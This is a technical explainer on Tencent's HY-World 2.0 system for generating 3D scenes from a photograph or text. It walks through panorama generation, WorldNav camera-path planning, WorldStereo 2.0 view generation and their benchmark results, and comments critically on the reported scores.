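The HY-World team compared HY-Pano 2.0 with three other systems for each kind of input, using scores from two models, CLIP and Q-Align. Higher is better for every score. CLIP turns images and texts into vectors, and its score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. CLIP-T compares the panorama with the text prompt, and CLIP-I compares it with the input image. Q-Align is a multimodal model trained to imitate human ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. It gives one score for technical quality and another for aesthetics. The team used it to rate each panorama both as a flat equirectangular image and as 12 ordinary perspective views, and averaged the scores of the views.

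| Text input | DiT360 | Matrix3D | HY-World 1.0 | HY-Pano 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-T | 0.248 | 0.238 | 0.250 | **0.258** |
| Quality, perspective | 3.788 | 2.983 | 3.992 | **4.103** |
| Quality, equirectangular | 4.436 | 4.258 | **4.493** | 4.403 |
| Aesthetics, perspective | 2.882 | 2.126 | **3.404** | 3.376 |
| Aesthetics, equirectangular | 4.072 | 3.880 | 4.186 | **4.247** |

| Image input | CubeDiff | GenEx | HY-World 1.0 | HY-Pano 2.0 |
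|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-I | 0.828 | 0.831 | 0.831 | **0.844** |
| Quality, perspective | 2.938 | 2.917 | 3.317 | **4.026** |
| Quality, equirectangular | 3.814 | 3.868 | 4.076 | **4.277** |
| Aesthetics, perspective | 2.319 | 2.445 | 2.638 | **3.208** |
| Aesthetics, equirectangular | 3.645 | 3.646 | 3.767 | **4.056** |

With image input, HY-Pano 2.0 leads on all five measures, some by a lot. With text input, the older HY-World 1.0 scores higher on two of the five, and DiT360 also beats the new model on equirectangular quality. The team writes that HY-Pano 2.0 leads on most of the Q-Align measures for text, but it leads on two of the four.

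The two tables show that perspective quality in version 1.0 was 0.68 points lower for image input than for text input. In 2.0 the gap is 0.08. Only image input went through the old warping step, so the smaller gap is what we would expect if warping had lowered quality in version 1.0. This isn't proof, because the training data and model size also changed, and the team didn't test the changes separately.

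The closest competitor, *360Anything*, is missing from the comparison. Hong and colleagues found that its code and weights were not available and had to rebuild it for their own tests. The HY-World team doesn't give the number of test images or a margin of error, so I would not read much into a difference as small as 3.404 against 3.376. Scores from different tests aren't comparable. For example, Tencent's earlier evaluation gave *HunyuanWorld 1.0* a CLIP-I of 85.1 (0.851 on the scale used here), higher than the new model's score.

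CLIP and Q-Align also miss some of what matters most in a panorama. *Panorama Generation From NFoV Image Done Right* (2025) tested CLIP on pairs of images with the same content but different distortion, and on pairs with different content but the same distortion. CLIP responded mainly to content and detected distortion poorly, so a panorama with a badly bent ceiling could still get a good CLIP score. *TanDiT* (2025) adds that CLIP is suited to ordinary perspective images and can't process long, detailed captions. The 12 perspective views are more natural input for Q-Align, but Q-Align rates how good a picture looks, so it could give a high score to an attractive room whose walls don't meet.

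*A Survey on Text-Driven 360-Degree Panorama Generation* (2025) lists three better-suited measures made for panoramas, including the Discontinuity Score, which measures visible seams. The HY-World team reports none of them, so its claim of a "perfectly seamless" result rests on example images. Its scores also don't separate the invented part of the panorama from the part already shown in the photograph. *360Anything* separates them by taking its test views only from the half of the panorama behind the camera.

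Every later stage depends on the panorama, but no score in the tables measures whether it is a good basis for a 3D scene. *Valerant* (2026), which presents a competing system, argues that errors in HY-World 2.0's panorama carry over into the views generated later and can grow there. In its user study, 83% of preferences went to Valerant. But the study compared finished results, so it can't show how much of the difference came from the panorama.

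## Planning where the camera should go

The panorama from HY-Pano 2.0 shows the room in every direction, but only from one spot. The back of the red chair and the floor behind it are still missing. WorldNav, the planning stage, works out where a camera has to go to see them. In about three minutes it produces up to 35 camera paths, paired with text instructions for the video model that will generate the new views.

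### From a panorama to a map of the room

WorldNav first estimates how far away everything is, using a depth model called MoGe-2. The model turns a single image into a 3D point for every pixel (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025). One branch of the network predicts the scene's shape without its size, and another predicts a single number that converts the result to metres. Keeping the two apart prevents errors in the size estimate from distorting the shape.

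MoGe-2 is designed for ordinary photographs, so a program first cuts the panorama into overlapping perspective views. *PanoVGGT* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, which has 12 views and is based on a dodecahedron. The HY-World team raised the number to 42. A dodecahedron has 12 faces and 30 edges, so the 30 extra views probably point at the edges. If each view is 90 degrees wide and high, it covers a sixth of all directions. Twelve views then cover each direction twice on average, and 42 cover it seven times, which gives the program more evidence about how neighbouring views fit together.

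The views have to fit together because the model judges the size of each one separately. Suppose one view puts the chair at 4 metres and the wall behind it at 7, and the next view puts them at 4.4 and 7.7. The shapes agree, but pasting the two views side by side would leave a step in the wall. ComfyUI, a program for building image-generation workflows, has a MoGe panorama tool that ignores the predicted sizes for this reason. MoGe's own merging procedure relies on ratios between neighbouring pixels. It looks for one panorama of log distances x that minimizes

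Σ [(xᵢ − xⱼ) − (log dₖᵢ − log dₖⱼ)]²

over all neighbouring pixels i and j and all views k. Here dₖᵢ is the distance of pixel i in view k. In the example, log(7/4) and log(7.7/4.4) are both 0.56, so the two views no longer conflict. A method called LSMR solves the resulting system, which is very large but consists mostly of zeros.

Running the depth model 42 times should take about 2.5 seconds, based on Microsoft's figure of 60 milliseconds per image for MoGe on an A100 processor. Merging 42 views is harder than merging 12, because they contribute about three and a half times as many equations, and the HY-World team moved this step to the graphics processor. *Unified Panoramic Geometry Estimation via Multi-View Foundation Models* (Bozic, Slavkovic and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer approach that avoids merging. It adapts a 3D reconstruction network to take in a whole panorama and predict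 depth, surface normals and a sky mask in one pass.

The merged depth map still contains errors in the sky and at the outlines of objects. The sky has no meaningful distance, and *MoGe* (2024) showed in experiments that training a network to assign it a huge distance makes the foreground less accurate. WorldNav uses vision-language tools to find the sky and mask it out. At outlines, a pixel on the edge of the chair's back may get a depth of 5.5 metres, which creates a point floating between the chair and the wall. WorldNav removes points where the depth jumps.

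Later stages use the panoramic point cloud as a memory of the scene and as a reference for aligning new depth maps. WorldNav checks for collisions with the coarse panoramic mesh by ray-casting, or following a straight line from a point until it hits one of the mesh's triangles.

Next, WorldNav finds the objects worth visiting. Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model from Alibaba, identifies the important landmarks and obstacles, and Meta's segmentation model SAM3 outlines them in the image. The 3D points inside an object's outline give its position in the scene. The program discards outliers because some of these points may belong to the background. For example, suppose a chair is 4 metres away and the wall is 3 metres behind it. If a tenth of the chair's points belonged to the wall, its average distance would come out as 4.3 metres.

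The last part of the map is the NavMesh, which records where the camera may travel. WorldNav builds it with Recast Navigation, an open-source library that games use to find the surfaces a character can walk on, and then makes three corrections:

- The raw NavMesh can lie slightly above or below the floor. The program casts many rays to find the ground and moves the misplaced corners onto it.
- It trims the edges so that the camera doesn't come too close to obstacles.
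- It connects isolated pieces by adding polygons between them.

A panorama is likely to leave the walkable area in isolated pieces, because each object hides a strip of floor behind it. Connecting the pieces is risky, since the program then treats unseen ground as walkable. This is reasonable for the floor behind a chair, but outdoors the hidden strip could be a ditch.

### Five kinds of path

All paths start at the centre of the panorama. *HY-World 2.0* describes five kinds:

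| Kind of path | Maximum number | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | 9 | General views from outside the centre |
| Surrounding | 5 | Sides and backs of the main objects |
| Reconstruction-aware | 10 | Hidden areas that show up as flaws in the mesh |
| Wandering | 3 | Distant walls and floors, such as the end of a street |
| Aerial | 8 | Views from above |

For the regular paths, WorldNav divides the panorama into three views, each 120 degrees wide. It places a target at the centre of each view, at the view's median depth, and moves the camera around that target, up by 45 degrees and sideways by 120 degrees in both directions. The upward movement comes first because it gives an overview, which helps the video model keep the background consistent. WorldNav also turns the raised paths a further 60 degrees sideways.

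These movements are too large for some rooms. If the camera starts 1.6 metres above the floor and its target is 4 metres away at the same height, a 45-degree rise would lift it 2.8 metres, to 4.4 metres above the floor, which is higher than most ceilings. WorldNav uses ray-casting to keep the camera out of the mesh and drops any path on which the camera would then hardly move, so a small room can get fewer than nine regular paths.

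The surrounding paths circle the most significant objects. For the chair, the calculation goes like this (the dimensions are only for illustration):

1. WorldNav chooses a radius that depends on the object's size, so that the whole object fits in the picture. An object that fits inside a sphere of radius s needs a distance of at least s / sin(α/2), where α is the camera's angle of view. With s = 0.6 metres and α = 44 degrees, that is 1.6 metres.
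2. It places 72 candidate positions on the circle, one every 5 degrees. At this radius they are 14 centimetres apart.
3. It checks each candidate by ray-casting against the NavMesh. The chair stands 2 metres from the south wall of the room. If the trimmed NavMesh ends half a metre from the wall, the nine southernmost candidates fail and 63 remain.
4. A greedy search, which takes the best next step without planning further ahead, links the remaining positions in both directions. The result is an arc of 310 degrees. If an end of the path strays from the circle, for instance around another piece of furniture, the program cuts it off.
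5. The camera still has to reach the arc. WorldNav uses Dijkstra's algorithm, which works outwards from the starting point and always continues from the position with the shortest total distance so far. It therefore finds the shortest route across the NavMesh to the nearer end of the arc.

In this example, the camera travels about 4 metres to the chair and almost 9 metres around it, capturing the back of the chair along the way.

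Reconstruction-aware paths target the places where the mesh has stretched triangles, like those in HunyuanWorld 1.0. Suppose the mesh has one corner every half degree, and a triangle bridges the gap between the chair and the wall. Two of its corners are 3.5 centimetres apart on the chair, and the third is on the wall, 3 metres farther back. The triangle is about 86 times as long as it is wide, while a triangle on a wall facing the camera has sides of similar length. The long triangle spans the space behind the chair that the camera couldn't see, and it doesn't match any real surface.

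WorldNav flags every triangle whose proportions exceed a fixed threshold. The chair's outline alone produces hundreds of these, so a filtering step called non-maximum suppression keeps a few representative centres and discards their neighbours. WorldNav links each centre to the nearest landmark and tries viewpoints around it. It selects a viewpoint whose vertical angle suits the missing area. If several qualify, it chooses the one with the widest view over the NavMesh. The camera then moves around the target while looking at it, which adds new views.

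The wandering paths go as far from the centre as possible. WorldNav divides the NavMesh into eight equal sectors and uses Dijkstra's algorithm to find the farthest point the camera can reach in each one. These paths are most useful in streets and corridors, where circling an object reveals little of the far end.

Finally, the aerial paths repeat surrounding and wandering paths with the camera pitched upward by 45 degrees. WorldNav reduces the angle if the view would run into the mesh. There are at most eight aerial paths, which matches the total of five surrounding and three wandering paths.

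### What each kind of path adds

The HY-World team tested the plan by building 3D Gaussians from the panorama alone, then adding the views from one kind of path after another. With only the panorama, the scenes had huge holes. The regular paths removed most of the large flaws, but the sides and backs of objects such as a car, a cabin and an arcade machine were still incomplete. Surrounding and reconstruction-aware paths filled these in. The wandering paths improved the texture of distant walls and floors, and the aerial paths let viewers see the scene from above.

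The evidence is a set of example images without scores, so we can't tell how much each kind of path contributes. The order also matters, because later paths can only fix what the earlier ones left over. The team added surrounding and reconstruction-aware paths in a single step, so we don't know whether searching for stretched triangles works better than just circling the objects. Each step also added more views, so a fairer test would compare the five kinds with an equal number of views along regular paths alone. Still, the geometry gives good reason to expect holes in the panorama-only scenes, and views of the back of a car very likely help to reconstruct it.

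### The cost of hand-written rules

WorldNav's rules need no training data, and a developer can see why the camera took a certain route. Other systems use similar rules. *Genie Sim PanoWorld* (2026), which generates indoor scenes, also builds a NavMesh from panoramic depth. It plans one 81-frame path that combines trips in all directions with closed loops. Each frame is a full panorama, so the system only has to decide where the camera goes. WorldNav also has to decide where the camera looks, which partly explains its complexity.

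One weakness is that fixed thresholds can't always distinguish a gap from distant floor. With the same half-degree mesh and a camera 1.6 metres above the ground, triangles on a flat floor 16 metres away are about ten times as long as they are wide, because the camera sees the floor at a shallow angle. If the chair stood only 30 centimetres from the wall, the triangles behind it would be about nine times as long as they are wide. Any threshold low enough to catch that gap would also flag the distant floor, where nothing is hidden.

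Object detection matters even more, because the number of surrounding and reconstruction-aware paths depends on how many objects the models find. If they find none, both kinds disappear, along with the aerial versions of the surrounding paths, which would leave at most 15 of the 35 paths. Tencent's *HY-World 2.0* model card describes the planning script as guided by a vision-language model, and that guidance happens during object detection.

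Errors in depth also carry over into the plan. In one failure case in *MoGe*, the model missed the thin structure of a fence and flattened it. If that happened here, ray-casting could miss the fence, and WorldNav might send the camera through it. Wang and colleagues improved fine detail in MoGe-2 by cleaning its training data, but very thin structures remain difficult. Conversely, a false surface blocks an open route. The HY-World team doesn't report how often either problem occurs.

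Starting every path at the centre lets the video model begin with a view that the panorama already shows, but it also limits the plan to what is visible from that point. WorldNav plans all the paths before the video model generates any new views, so it can't adjust them to what those views show. For example, if the panorama shows a half-open door, a wandering path can go as far as the visible floor behind it, but no path goes through a second door around the corner that appears only once the camera gets there.

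## Generating new views along the paths

WorldNav plans up to 35 camera paths, and WorldStereo 2.0, a video diffusion model, generates what a camera would see along each one. The views have to be sharp, follow the planned camera poses and be consistent with one another. If one path circles the red chair and another passes behind it, the back of the chair should match in both sets of views.

*WorldStereo* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) described the first version of the model in March, a month before HY-World 2.0 came out. Version 2.0 has about 17 billion parameters, and Tencent released its weights on 18 May, according to the *HY-World 2.0* model card.

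### Several short clips instead of one long one

Zhang and colleagues generate several video clips of ordinary length, each in a single computation, and use two memories to carry information from one clip to the next. Existing open video models are suited to clips of this length, so the team could build on Alibaba's Wan2.1, which has 14 billion parameters. Generating one long clip of the whole room in a single computation would keep the frames consistent, but it would take a lot of computing power and reduce picture quality. Generating the long clip piece by piece, as WorldPlay does, lets errors build up and makes the camera follow its path less precisely.

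Camera control builds on *Uni3C*, a method that Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) developed at Alibaba. Cao is also one of *WorldStereo*'s two lead authors. Uni3C keeps the video model's weights fixed and trains a small side network of 0.95 billion parameters, which feeds camera information into the video model's first 20 layers. The connecting layers start with all their weights at zero, so the video model initially works exactly as it did before, and the side network gains influence gradually during training. This preserves most of what the video model learned from ordinary video.

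WorldStereo 1.0 had two side networks. The first handled camera control and the global memory, and the second handled the local memory. WorldStereo 2.0 keeps the first, moves the local memory into the main network, and trains part of the main network too. Its three training stages cover camera control, memory and speed, in that order.

### One latent for each view

Wan's encoder shrinks a video by a factor of eight in height and width and by four in time. It encodes the first frame as one latent and each later group of four frames as another, so an 81-frame clip, the length Zhang and colleagues used, becomes 21 latents.

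Sharing works well when the four frames are nearly alike. But if the camera turns by 120 degrees during the clip, it turns 1.5 degrees per frame. At the example photograph's focal length of 800 pixels, this shifts the room by about 21 pixels per frame near the centre of the picture. The shift between the first and last frame of a group is 63 pixels, or almost eight cells of the latent. Each cell then has to encode four different parts of the room in the same number of values it would use for one. The decoded frames show motion blur and bent shapes, which carry over into any 3D reconstruction. A slower camera avoids the blur, but its frames are so similar that most add nothing to the reconstruction.

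To solve this, HY-World 2.0 generates fewer, more widely spaced frames and encodes each one as a separate image. This didn't require a new encoder, because most video encoders already treat the first frame as a still image. They do so because a model that animates a photograph needs a faithful copy of it. The team encodes every frame this way and calls the result Keyframe-VAE (a VAE, or variational autoencoder, is the usual type of encoder and decoder for latents).

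In the example, the same 21 latents could hold 21 keyframes spaced 6 degrees apart. The transformer would process the same amount of data, and the camera would still cover 120 degrees. Neighbouring keyframes would overlap by about 90%, since the photograph spans 62 degrees. Each keyframe is encoded and decoded independently, so several processors can share the work.

*HY-World 2.0* credits the idea to FlashWorld, a model that turns an image or text into a 3D scene in about 9 seconds on one Nvidia H20 processor. *FlashWorld* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 24 keyframes per scene and kept 24 separate latents. *PixWorld* (2026) lists Gen3C, a video-based system, at 121 frames per scene.

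FlashWorld also uses keyframes, but its network can either generate the images directly, which makes them sharp but inconsistent, or predict 3D Gaussians and render the images from those, which makes them consistent but blurry. Li and colleagues trained the second mode to match the picture quality of the first. WorldStereo 2.0 only generates images and leaves the 3D reconstruction for later, so its consistency has to come from the memories.

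### Steering with points and rays

A clip starts from a view that the system already has. To steer the camera, the program turns this view into a point cloud and draws the points as they would look from each later pose. The formula is nearly the same as the one for the example photograph:

P(x) ≃ R · D(x) · K⁻¹ · x̂

Here x is a pixel in the starting view and x̂ is the same pixel written as [u, v, 1]. D(x) is its estimated depth, K holds the lens properties, and R now stands for the camera's position as well as its rotation. For the top edge of the chair's back, at column 680 and row 420, the result is the same point as before, 1 metre to the right, half a metre down and 4 metres ahead.

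Suppose the next pose on the path is 1 metre to the right. From there, the point is 0 metres to the right, half a metre down and 4 metres ahead, so it appears at column 480 + 800 · (0/4) = 480 and row 320 + 800 · (0.5/4) = 420. The program repeats this for every point in every keyframe. The pictures are rough and full of holes, but they show where everything visible in the starting view should go. Keyframe-VAE encodes them, and the side network passes the information to the video model.

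*HY-World 2.0* defines R and K in this formula as belonging to the target view, which is probably a slip. In Cao and colleagues' original version, they belong to the starting view, where the depth comes from. If the program used the target pose both to place the points and to draw them, every pixel would land back where it started, and the chair's edge would stay at column 680 however far the camera moved.

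If the camera turns towards a part of the room that the point cloud doesn't cover, the drawing is blank and can't guide it. The side network therefore also receives Plücker rays, which describe each pixel's line of sight with six numbers, three for its direction d and three for the cross product o × d, where o is the camera's position. In coordinates of right, down and forward, a camera at (0, 0, 0) looking straight ahead has d = (0, 0, 1) and o × d = (0, 0, 0) for its central pixel. If the camera moves 1 metre to the right, d stays the same but o × d becomes (0, −1, 0). The six numbers therefore differ between two parallel lines of sight, and they don't depend on what is in the scene.

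### The global memory

The points from the starting view describe only what that view shows. For a camera that goes around the chair and ends up facing the opposite wall, the useful points are elsewhere in the panorama. The global-geometric memory adds them:

P_global = [P_start, P_other]

The brackets mean that the program combines the two sets of points. During training, P_other comes from other views of the same scene. When WorldStereo 2.0 generates a world, it uses the panoramic point cloud from the planning stage as P_other. The program draws this cloud from every planned pose, so each keyframe begins with a rough picture of the walls, floor and furniture in their proper places.

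The model needs extra training to make use of this picture. Cao and colleagues had found that Uni3C still produced good video when the point cloud was poor, because the points mainly conveyed the camera's movement. This helps when the depth comes from a single image and may be wrong, but it also means the shapes in the cloud have little effect on the video, even when they are perfect. Training with the larger clouds makes the video match those shapes more closely.

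Version 1.0 kept adding to its cloud. After each clip, Tencent's reconstruction model WorldMirror turned the new frames into points, and the program calculated the scale, rotation and shift that best matched them to the existing cloud. In version 2.0 the cloud stays as it was in the planning stage, so a badly placed point from one clip can't distort the next, as it could in Voyager. But the cloud also never gains points for the back of the chair, so if two paths both show the back, only the local memory can make the two views match.

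### The local memory

Point clouds are also too coarse for details such as the weave of the chair's seat, so the system keeps a memory bank of finished images and their camera poses. The bank starts with ordinary perspective views cut from the panorama, and the system adds the new keyframes after each clip.

Before the model generates a view of the chair from behind, the program searches the bank for images that show the same part of the room. It compares the volume of space in front of the new camera with the volume in front of each stored image's camera, and picks the image with the largest overlap. If an earlier path has circled the chair, the search can find a keyframe that shows its back. But like WorldPlay's search, it can mistakenly match two cameras on opposite sides of a wall.

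The program then places the retrieved image directly to the right of the view that the model has to generate, as if the two were halves of one wide picture. For an image the size of the example photograph, the latent of the target view occupies columns 0 to 119, and that of the retrieved image columns 120 to 239. Both halves get the same time label, so the old view doesn't lose influence because of its age. (Temporal reframing serves the same purpose in WorldPlay.)

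A video model is trained on clips in which consecutive frames show consecutive moments. The retrieved images may come from different paths in no particular order, so adding them to the clip as extra frames could break this pattern. Zhang and colleagues instead use a side-by-side arrangement, which they took from methods that fill in part of a picture by copying from a reference image. The mechanism, spatial-stereo memory, is named after stereo matching, which finds the same points in two images of a scene.

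The HY-World team calls its revised version SSM++. It differs from the original in several ways:

- Version 1.0 processed the pairs in a separate 20-layer network, while 2.0 does so in the main one.
- In 1.0, attention in that separate network could only link a view with its own retrieved image. In 2.0, all the views in a clip and all the retrieved images can influence one another.
- Version 1.0 retrieved an image for every fourth frame, which is one per latent. Version 2.0 retrieves only the most relevant images, so some keyframes have no partner.
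- To show which parts of a pair match, 1.0 supplied a pointmap, an image whose colours encode each pixel's position in space. Version 2.0 supplies only the two camera poses, as seven numbers each (four for rotation and three for position). A small network converts them into a form that the transformer can use.

With the last change, the local memory no longer depends on accurate depth, but the model now has to match corresponding parts of the images on its own. The pointmap was important for finding the right regions in *WorldStereo*, so the change probably works only because the main network now also learns this task.

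### Training with damaged inputs

After the first few paths, many of the images in the system's memory bank are ones it generated. When Zhang and colleagues tested version 1.0 on ten panoramic scenes, 46% of the retrieved images were generated with one order of paths. Adding generated images to a bank that held only views from the panorama raised the total overlap score from 167.2 to 177.6. The generated images were useful, but a model trained only on clean images and accurate points may copy every flaw in its memory.

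To prevent this, the HY-World team damages the training inputs. It scales down half of the depth maps, which mixes the depths at the edges of objects, and slightly blurs the depth maps of 10% of the samples. This creates floating points like those that WorldNav removes from the panoramic point cloud. For half of the real scenes, the team also leaves the depth model's errors uncorrected. With stronger distortion, the model relied too little on the points, and the shapes in different clips no longer matched.

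For the local memory, the team adds motion blur and colour changes to the retrieved images. It also crops them at random so that the model learns to handle pairs with little overlap.

Even undamaged training pairs are hard to find, because few real datasets contain several camera paths through the same place. The team therefore took the target views from one stretch of a video and the retrieved images from another stretch that overlaps it by 30 to 90%. Some of the retrieved images then lie outside the target path, so the model has to do more than fill in the gaps between them. The team also rendered scenes in Unreal Engine with several paths through each one.

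### From 40 steps to four

The first WorldStereo used 40 denoising steps per clip and ran the network twice at each step to follow its inputs more closely. Generating one clip on eight H20 processors took 173 seconds before distillation and 9 seconds after.

Both versions of WorldStereo use distribution matching distillation. It involves three copies of the model: a fast student that generates images in four steps, a frozen teacher, and a third network that keeps learning what the student's images look like. The training signal for the student is

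∇L = −average of [(s_real − s_fake) · dx/dθ]

Here x is the student's output, θ is the student's weights, and dx/dθ describes how the output would change with the weights. The program adds noise to a copy of x, then uses two networks to compute the s terms, called scores. Each score gives the direction in which to change the noisy copy to make it more probable. The teacher computes s_real, which is the score for images like the teacher's, and the third network computes s_fake, which is the score for images like the student's.

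A formula in *FlashWorld* makes the difference easier to understand. If μ is a network's guess at the clean image behind the noise, then

s_real − s_fake = (α/σ²) · (μ_real − μ_fake)

where α and σ are the shares of image and noise in the mixture. Suppose one number in the latent of the chair's back is 0.5 in the student's output. The program adds noise, and the teacher guesses that the clean value was 0.7, while the third network guesses 0.5. The difference is positive, so training pushes the student's value up. When the two guesses are the same, the push disappears. Without the third network, the student would drift towards the few images that the teacher considers most probable, and its rooms would lose their variety.

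The third network has to keep up with the student, so it gets five updates for each student update. *FlashWorld* also uses a training signal from a network that learns to distinguish real images from generated ones. The HY-World team left this out because it slowed training and made little difference.

Version 1.0 was distilled without its memories because too little training data had well-aligned depth. Zhang and colleagues attached the memories to the fast model afterwards, and the memories worked without further training. For version 2.0, the team included the memories in the distillation, because SSM++ doesn't need depth and plenty of rendered scenes were now available. This takes a little more compute but, according to the team, improves both camera control and memory.

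### How well the camera follows its path

The HY-World team tested camera control in versions 1.0 and 2.0, without their memories, on 100 images with difficult camera paths. The translation error measures how far off the camera's position is, and the trajectory error measures how far off the whole path is. Lower is better for all three errors, and higher is better for Q-Align, the visual quality score also used in the panorama tests.

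| Method | Rotation error | Translation error | Trajectory error | Q-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEVA | 1.690 | 1.578 | 2.879 | 3.232 |
| Gen3C | 0.944 | 1.580 | 2.789 | 3.353 |
| WorldPlay | 3.481 | 1.288 | 2.722 | 3.628 |
| WorldCompass | 3.452 | 1.068 | 2.379 | 3.615 |
| WorldStereo 1.0 | 0.762 | 1.245 | 2.141 | 4.149 |
| WorldStereo 2.0 | **0.492** | **0.968** | **1.768** | **4.205** |

Version 2.0's rotation error is 35% lower than version 1.0's, and the other two errors are 22% and 17% lower. Its pictures are only slightly better. But on CLIP-IQA+, another automatic quality score, it gets 0.544, slightly below WorldPlay's 0.552 and version 1.0's 0.547.

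These scores depend on the model used to measure them. In the tests of version 1.0, Zhang and colleagues used WorldMirror to estimate the camera path from the generated video. If a video is blurry or inconsistent, the estimate gets worse, even if the camera moved correctly. The scores also depend on how difficult the paths are. In its own paper, version 1.0 had a rotation error of just 0.132 without its memories.

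A second experiment tested how much of the main network to train. The network's layers contain self-attention, which relates parts of the images to each other, cross-attention, which brings in the text, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. The last two columns come from a user study.

| Frozen parts of the main network | Encoder | Rotation error | Trajectory error | Q-Align | Users: camera | Users: quality |
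|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | Video | 0.762 | 2.141 | 4.149 | 84.85% | 46.46% |
| Everything | Keyframe | 0.768 | 2.027 | 4.060 | – | – |
| Nothing | Keyframe | 0.578 | 2.245 | **4.237** | **93.81%** | 60.61% |
| Cross-attention | Keyframe | 0.684 | 2.111 | 4.181 | 93.13% | 60.95% |
| Cross-attention and feed-forward | Keyframe | **0.492** | **1.768** | 4.205 | 92.44% | **64.39%** |

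Training everything gave the best automatic quality score, but the image style drifted slightly during a clip, which the team attributes to overfitting. The team chose the setting in the last row. Users rated its picture quality highest, although they slightly preferred the camera movement of the other two trained versions.

The table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from keyframes. Changing only the encoder left the rotation error almost the same and lowered picture quality. The team considers this an unfair test because the main network hadn't been trained on latents of this kind. A fair test would keep the video encoder and train the same layers, but the table doesn't include one, so some of the improvement could come from training more of the network. The better evidence for keyframes comes from example images that the team encoded and decoded without generating anything. The video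 encoder damages these images, while Keyframe-VAE preserves them well.

### What the memories add

The team tested the memories by comparing generated views with the true ones. The table shows the main configurations, each adding to the one before unless noted.

| Configuration | PSNR | Rotation error | Trajectory error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera control only | 16.13 | 0.396 | 0.071 |
| + both memories | 20.94 | 0.407 | 0.046 |
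| + trainable feed-forward layers | 21.56 | 0.351 | **0.035** |
| + damaged point clouds | 21.36 | 0.360 | 0.053 |
| + damaged retrieved images | 20.86 | 0.322 | 0.067 |
| + camera poses for the local memory | 21.06 | 0.329 | 0.048 |
| Same, but with retrieved images as extra frames | 19.83 | 0.545 | 0.114 |
| Side by side again, with twice the batch size | 21.63 | **0.296** | 0.041 |
| + distillation | **21.84** | 0.316 | 0.072 |

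The two memories together raise PSNR by 4.8 decibels, which means the typical error falls from about 16% of the brightness range to 9%. The team added both at once, so the table shows only their combined effect. Zhang and colleagues measured the effects separately for version 1.0, where the global memory raised PSNR from 14.64 to 17.45 and the local memory then raised it to 18.40.

Placing the references side by side also works better than adding them as extra frames, with a score of 21.06 against 19.83. The extra-frame variant includes all the changes up to the camera poses, so comparing it with 20.94, the first result with memory, would mix in the effects of the other changes. Its rotation and trajectory errors are even higher than those of the model without memory, so badly arranged references can be worse for camera control than none.

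Damaging the inputs lowers PSNR from 21.56 to 20.86. The team accepts this loss on clean data to gain robustness, which is reasonable. But the table includes no test with flawed inputs, so it doesn't show whether the model became more robust.

Distillation raises PSNR slightly, but the trajectory error increases from 0.041 to 0.072, about the same as without any memory. The team describes camera control after distillation as comparable, which is fair for rotation but generous for position.

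### Rebuilding real places from one photograph

The most demanding test starts with a single photograph of a real place. The model generates views along several paths, a program reconstructs a point cloud from them, and the team compares it with a cloud computed from many real photographs. Precision is the percentage of generated points that lie close to a real one. Recall is the percentage of real points that have a generated one nearby. F1 combines the two:

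F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The scenes come from two standard collections, Tanks-and-Temples and MipNeRF360. "Lyra" is the first version of that model, not the newer Lyra 2.0.

| Method | Tanks: precision | Tanks: recall | Tanks: F1 | MipNeRF360: precision | MipNeRF360: recall | MipNeRF360: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEVA | 33.59 | 35.34 | 36.73 | 22.38 | 55.63 | 28.75 |
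| Gen3C | 46.73 | 25.51 | 31.24 | 23.28 | **75.37** | 35.26 |
| Lyra | **50.38** | 28.67 | 32.54 | 30.02 | 58.60 | 36.05 |
| FlashWorld | 26.58 | 20.72 | 22.29 | 35.97 | 53.77 | 42.60 |
| WorldStereo 2.0 | 43.62 | 41.02 | 41.43 | **43.19** | 65.32 | **51.27** |
| WorldStereo 2.0, distilled | 40.41 | **44.41** | **43.16** | 42.34 | 64.83 | 50.52 |

WorldStereo 2.0 has a higher F1 than all four rivals on both collections because it balances precision and recall, but it doesn't lead on every measure. On Tanks-and-Temples, Lyra and Gen3C have higher precision, meaning a larger share of their points are correct, but they cover much less of the scene. On MipNeRF360, Gen3C has the best recall by ten percentage points, but fewer than a quarter of its points are close to a real surface.

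Two of the F1 scores for Tanks-and-Temples are too high for the precision and recall printed with them. F1 is never higher than the ordinary average of precision and recall, even when all three are averaged over several scenes. For SEVA, the average of 33.59 and 35.34 is 34.47, but the printed F1 is 36.73. For the distilled model, the average is 42.41 and the printed F1 is 43.16. Either at least one number in each row is wrong, or the columns cover different sets of scenes. The model card repeats the same figures.

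WorldStereo still leads despite the errors, because even SEVA's printed score is below the full model's 41.43. But the errors make it unclear whether the distilled model beats the full one on Tanks-and-Temples. If the distilled model's precision and recall are correct, its F1 is at most 42.41 and could be below 41.43. The distilled model does score higher on a separate measure that covers many distance thresholds, at 60.09 against 58.19.

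One photograph doesn't determine what is behind the objects in it, so scores of 40 or 50 aren't necessarily poor. A model that generates a plausible chair back loses points if the real one has a different shape. The score therefore depends on luck as well as consistency, although luck should even out over enough scenes.

WorldStereo 1.0 isn't in the table. Its own paper reports an F1 of 57.8 on Tanks-and-Temples and 40.6 on MipNeRF360, but the paths were easier, so these scores don't show which version is better. On Tanks-and-Temples, version 1.0 had an F1 of 44.7 without memory, 48.5 with the global memory and 57.8 with both the global and local memories. The local memory therefore mattered more for reconstruction, although the global one had the larger effect on PSNR. This is likely because small disagreements between views barely change the brightness of most pixels but prevent the views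 from fitting together in 3D. The HY-World team directly compared versions 1.0 and 2.0 only on camera control and picture quality, without memory, so the improvement of SSM++ over the original local memory hasn't been measured.

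## Recovering geometry from images

WorldStereo 2.0 generates flat images. To turn them into a 3D scene, the system needs the distance to the point shown in each pixel, which WorldMirror 2.0 estimates for many images together. The same network also reconstructs real places from photographs or video. It upgrades the model that Liu, Min and colleagues (2025) presented in *WorldMirror*.

### Five kinds of output in one pass

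Traditional software reconstructs a room from photographs by finding matching points between them, then repeatedly adjusting the estimated camera and point positions until they fit the images. WorldMirror skips this loop and predicts points, depth maps, normals, cameras and Gaussians together.

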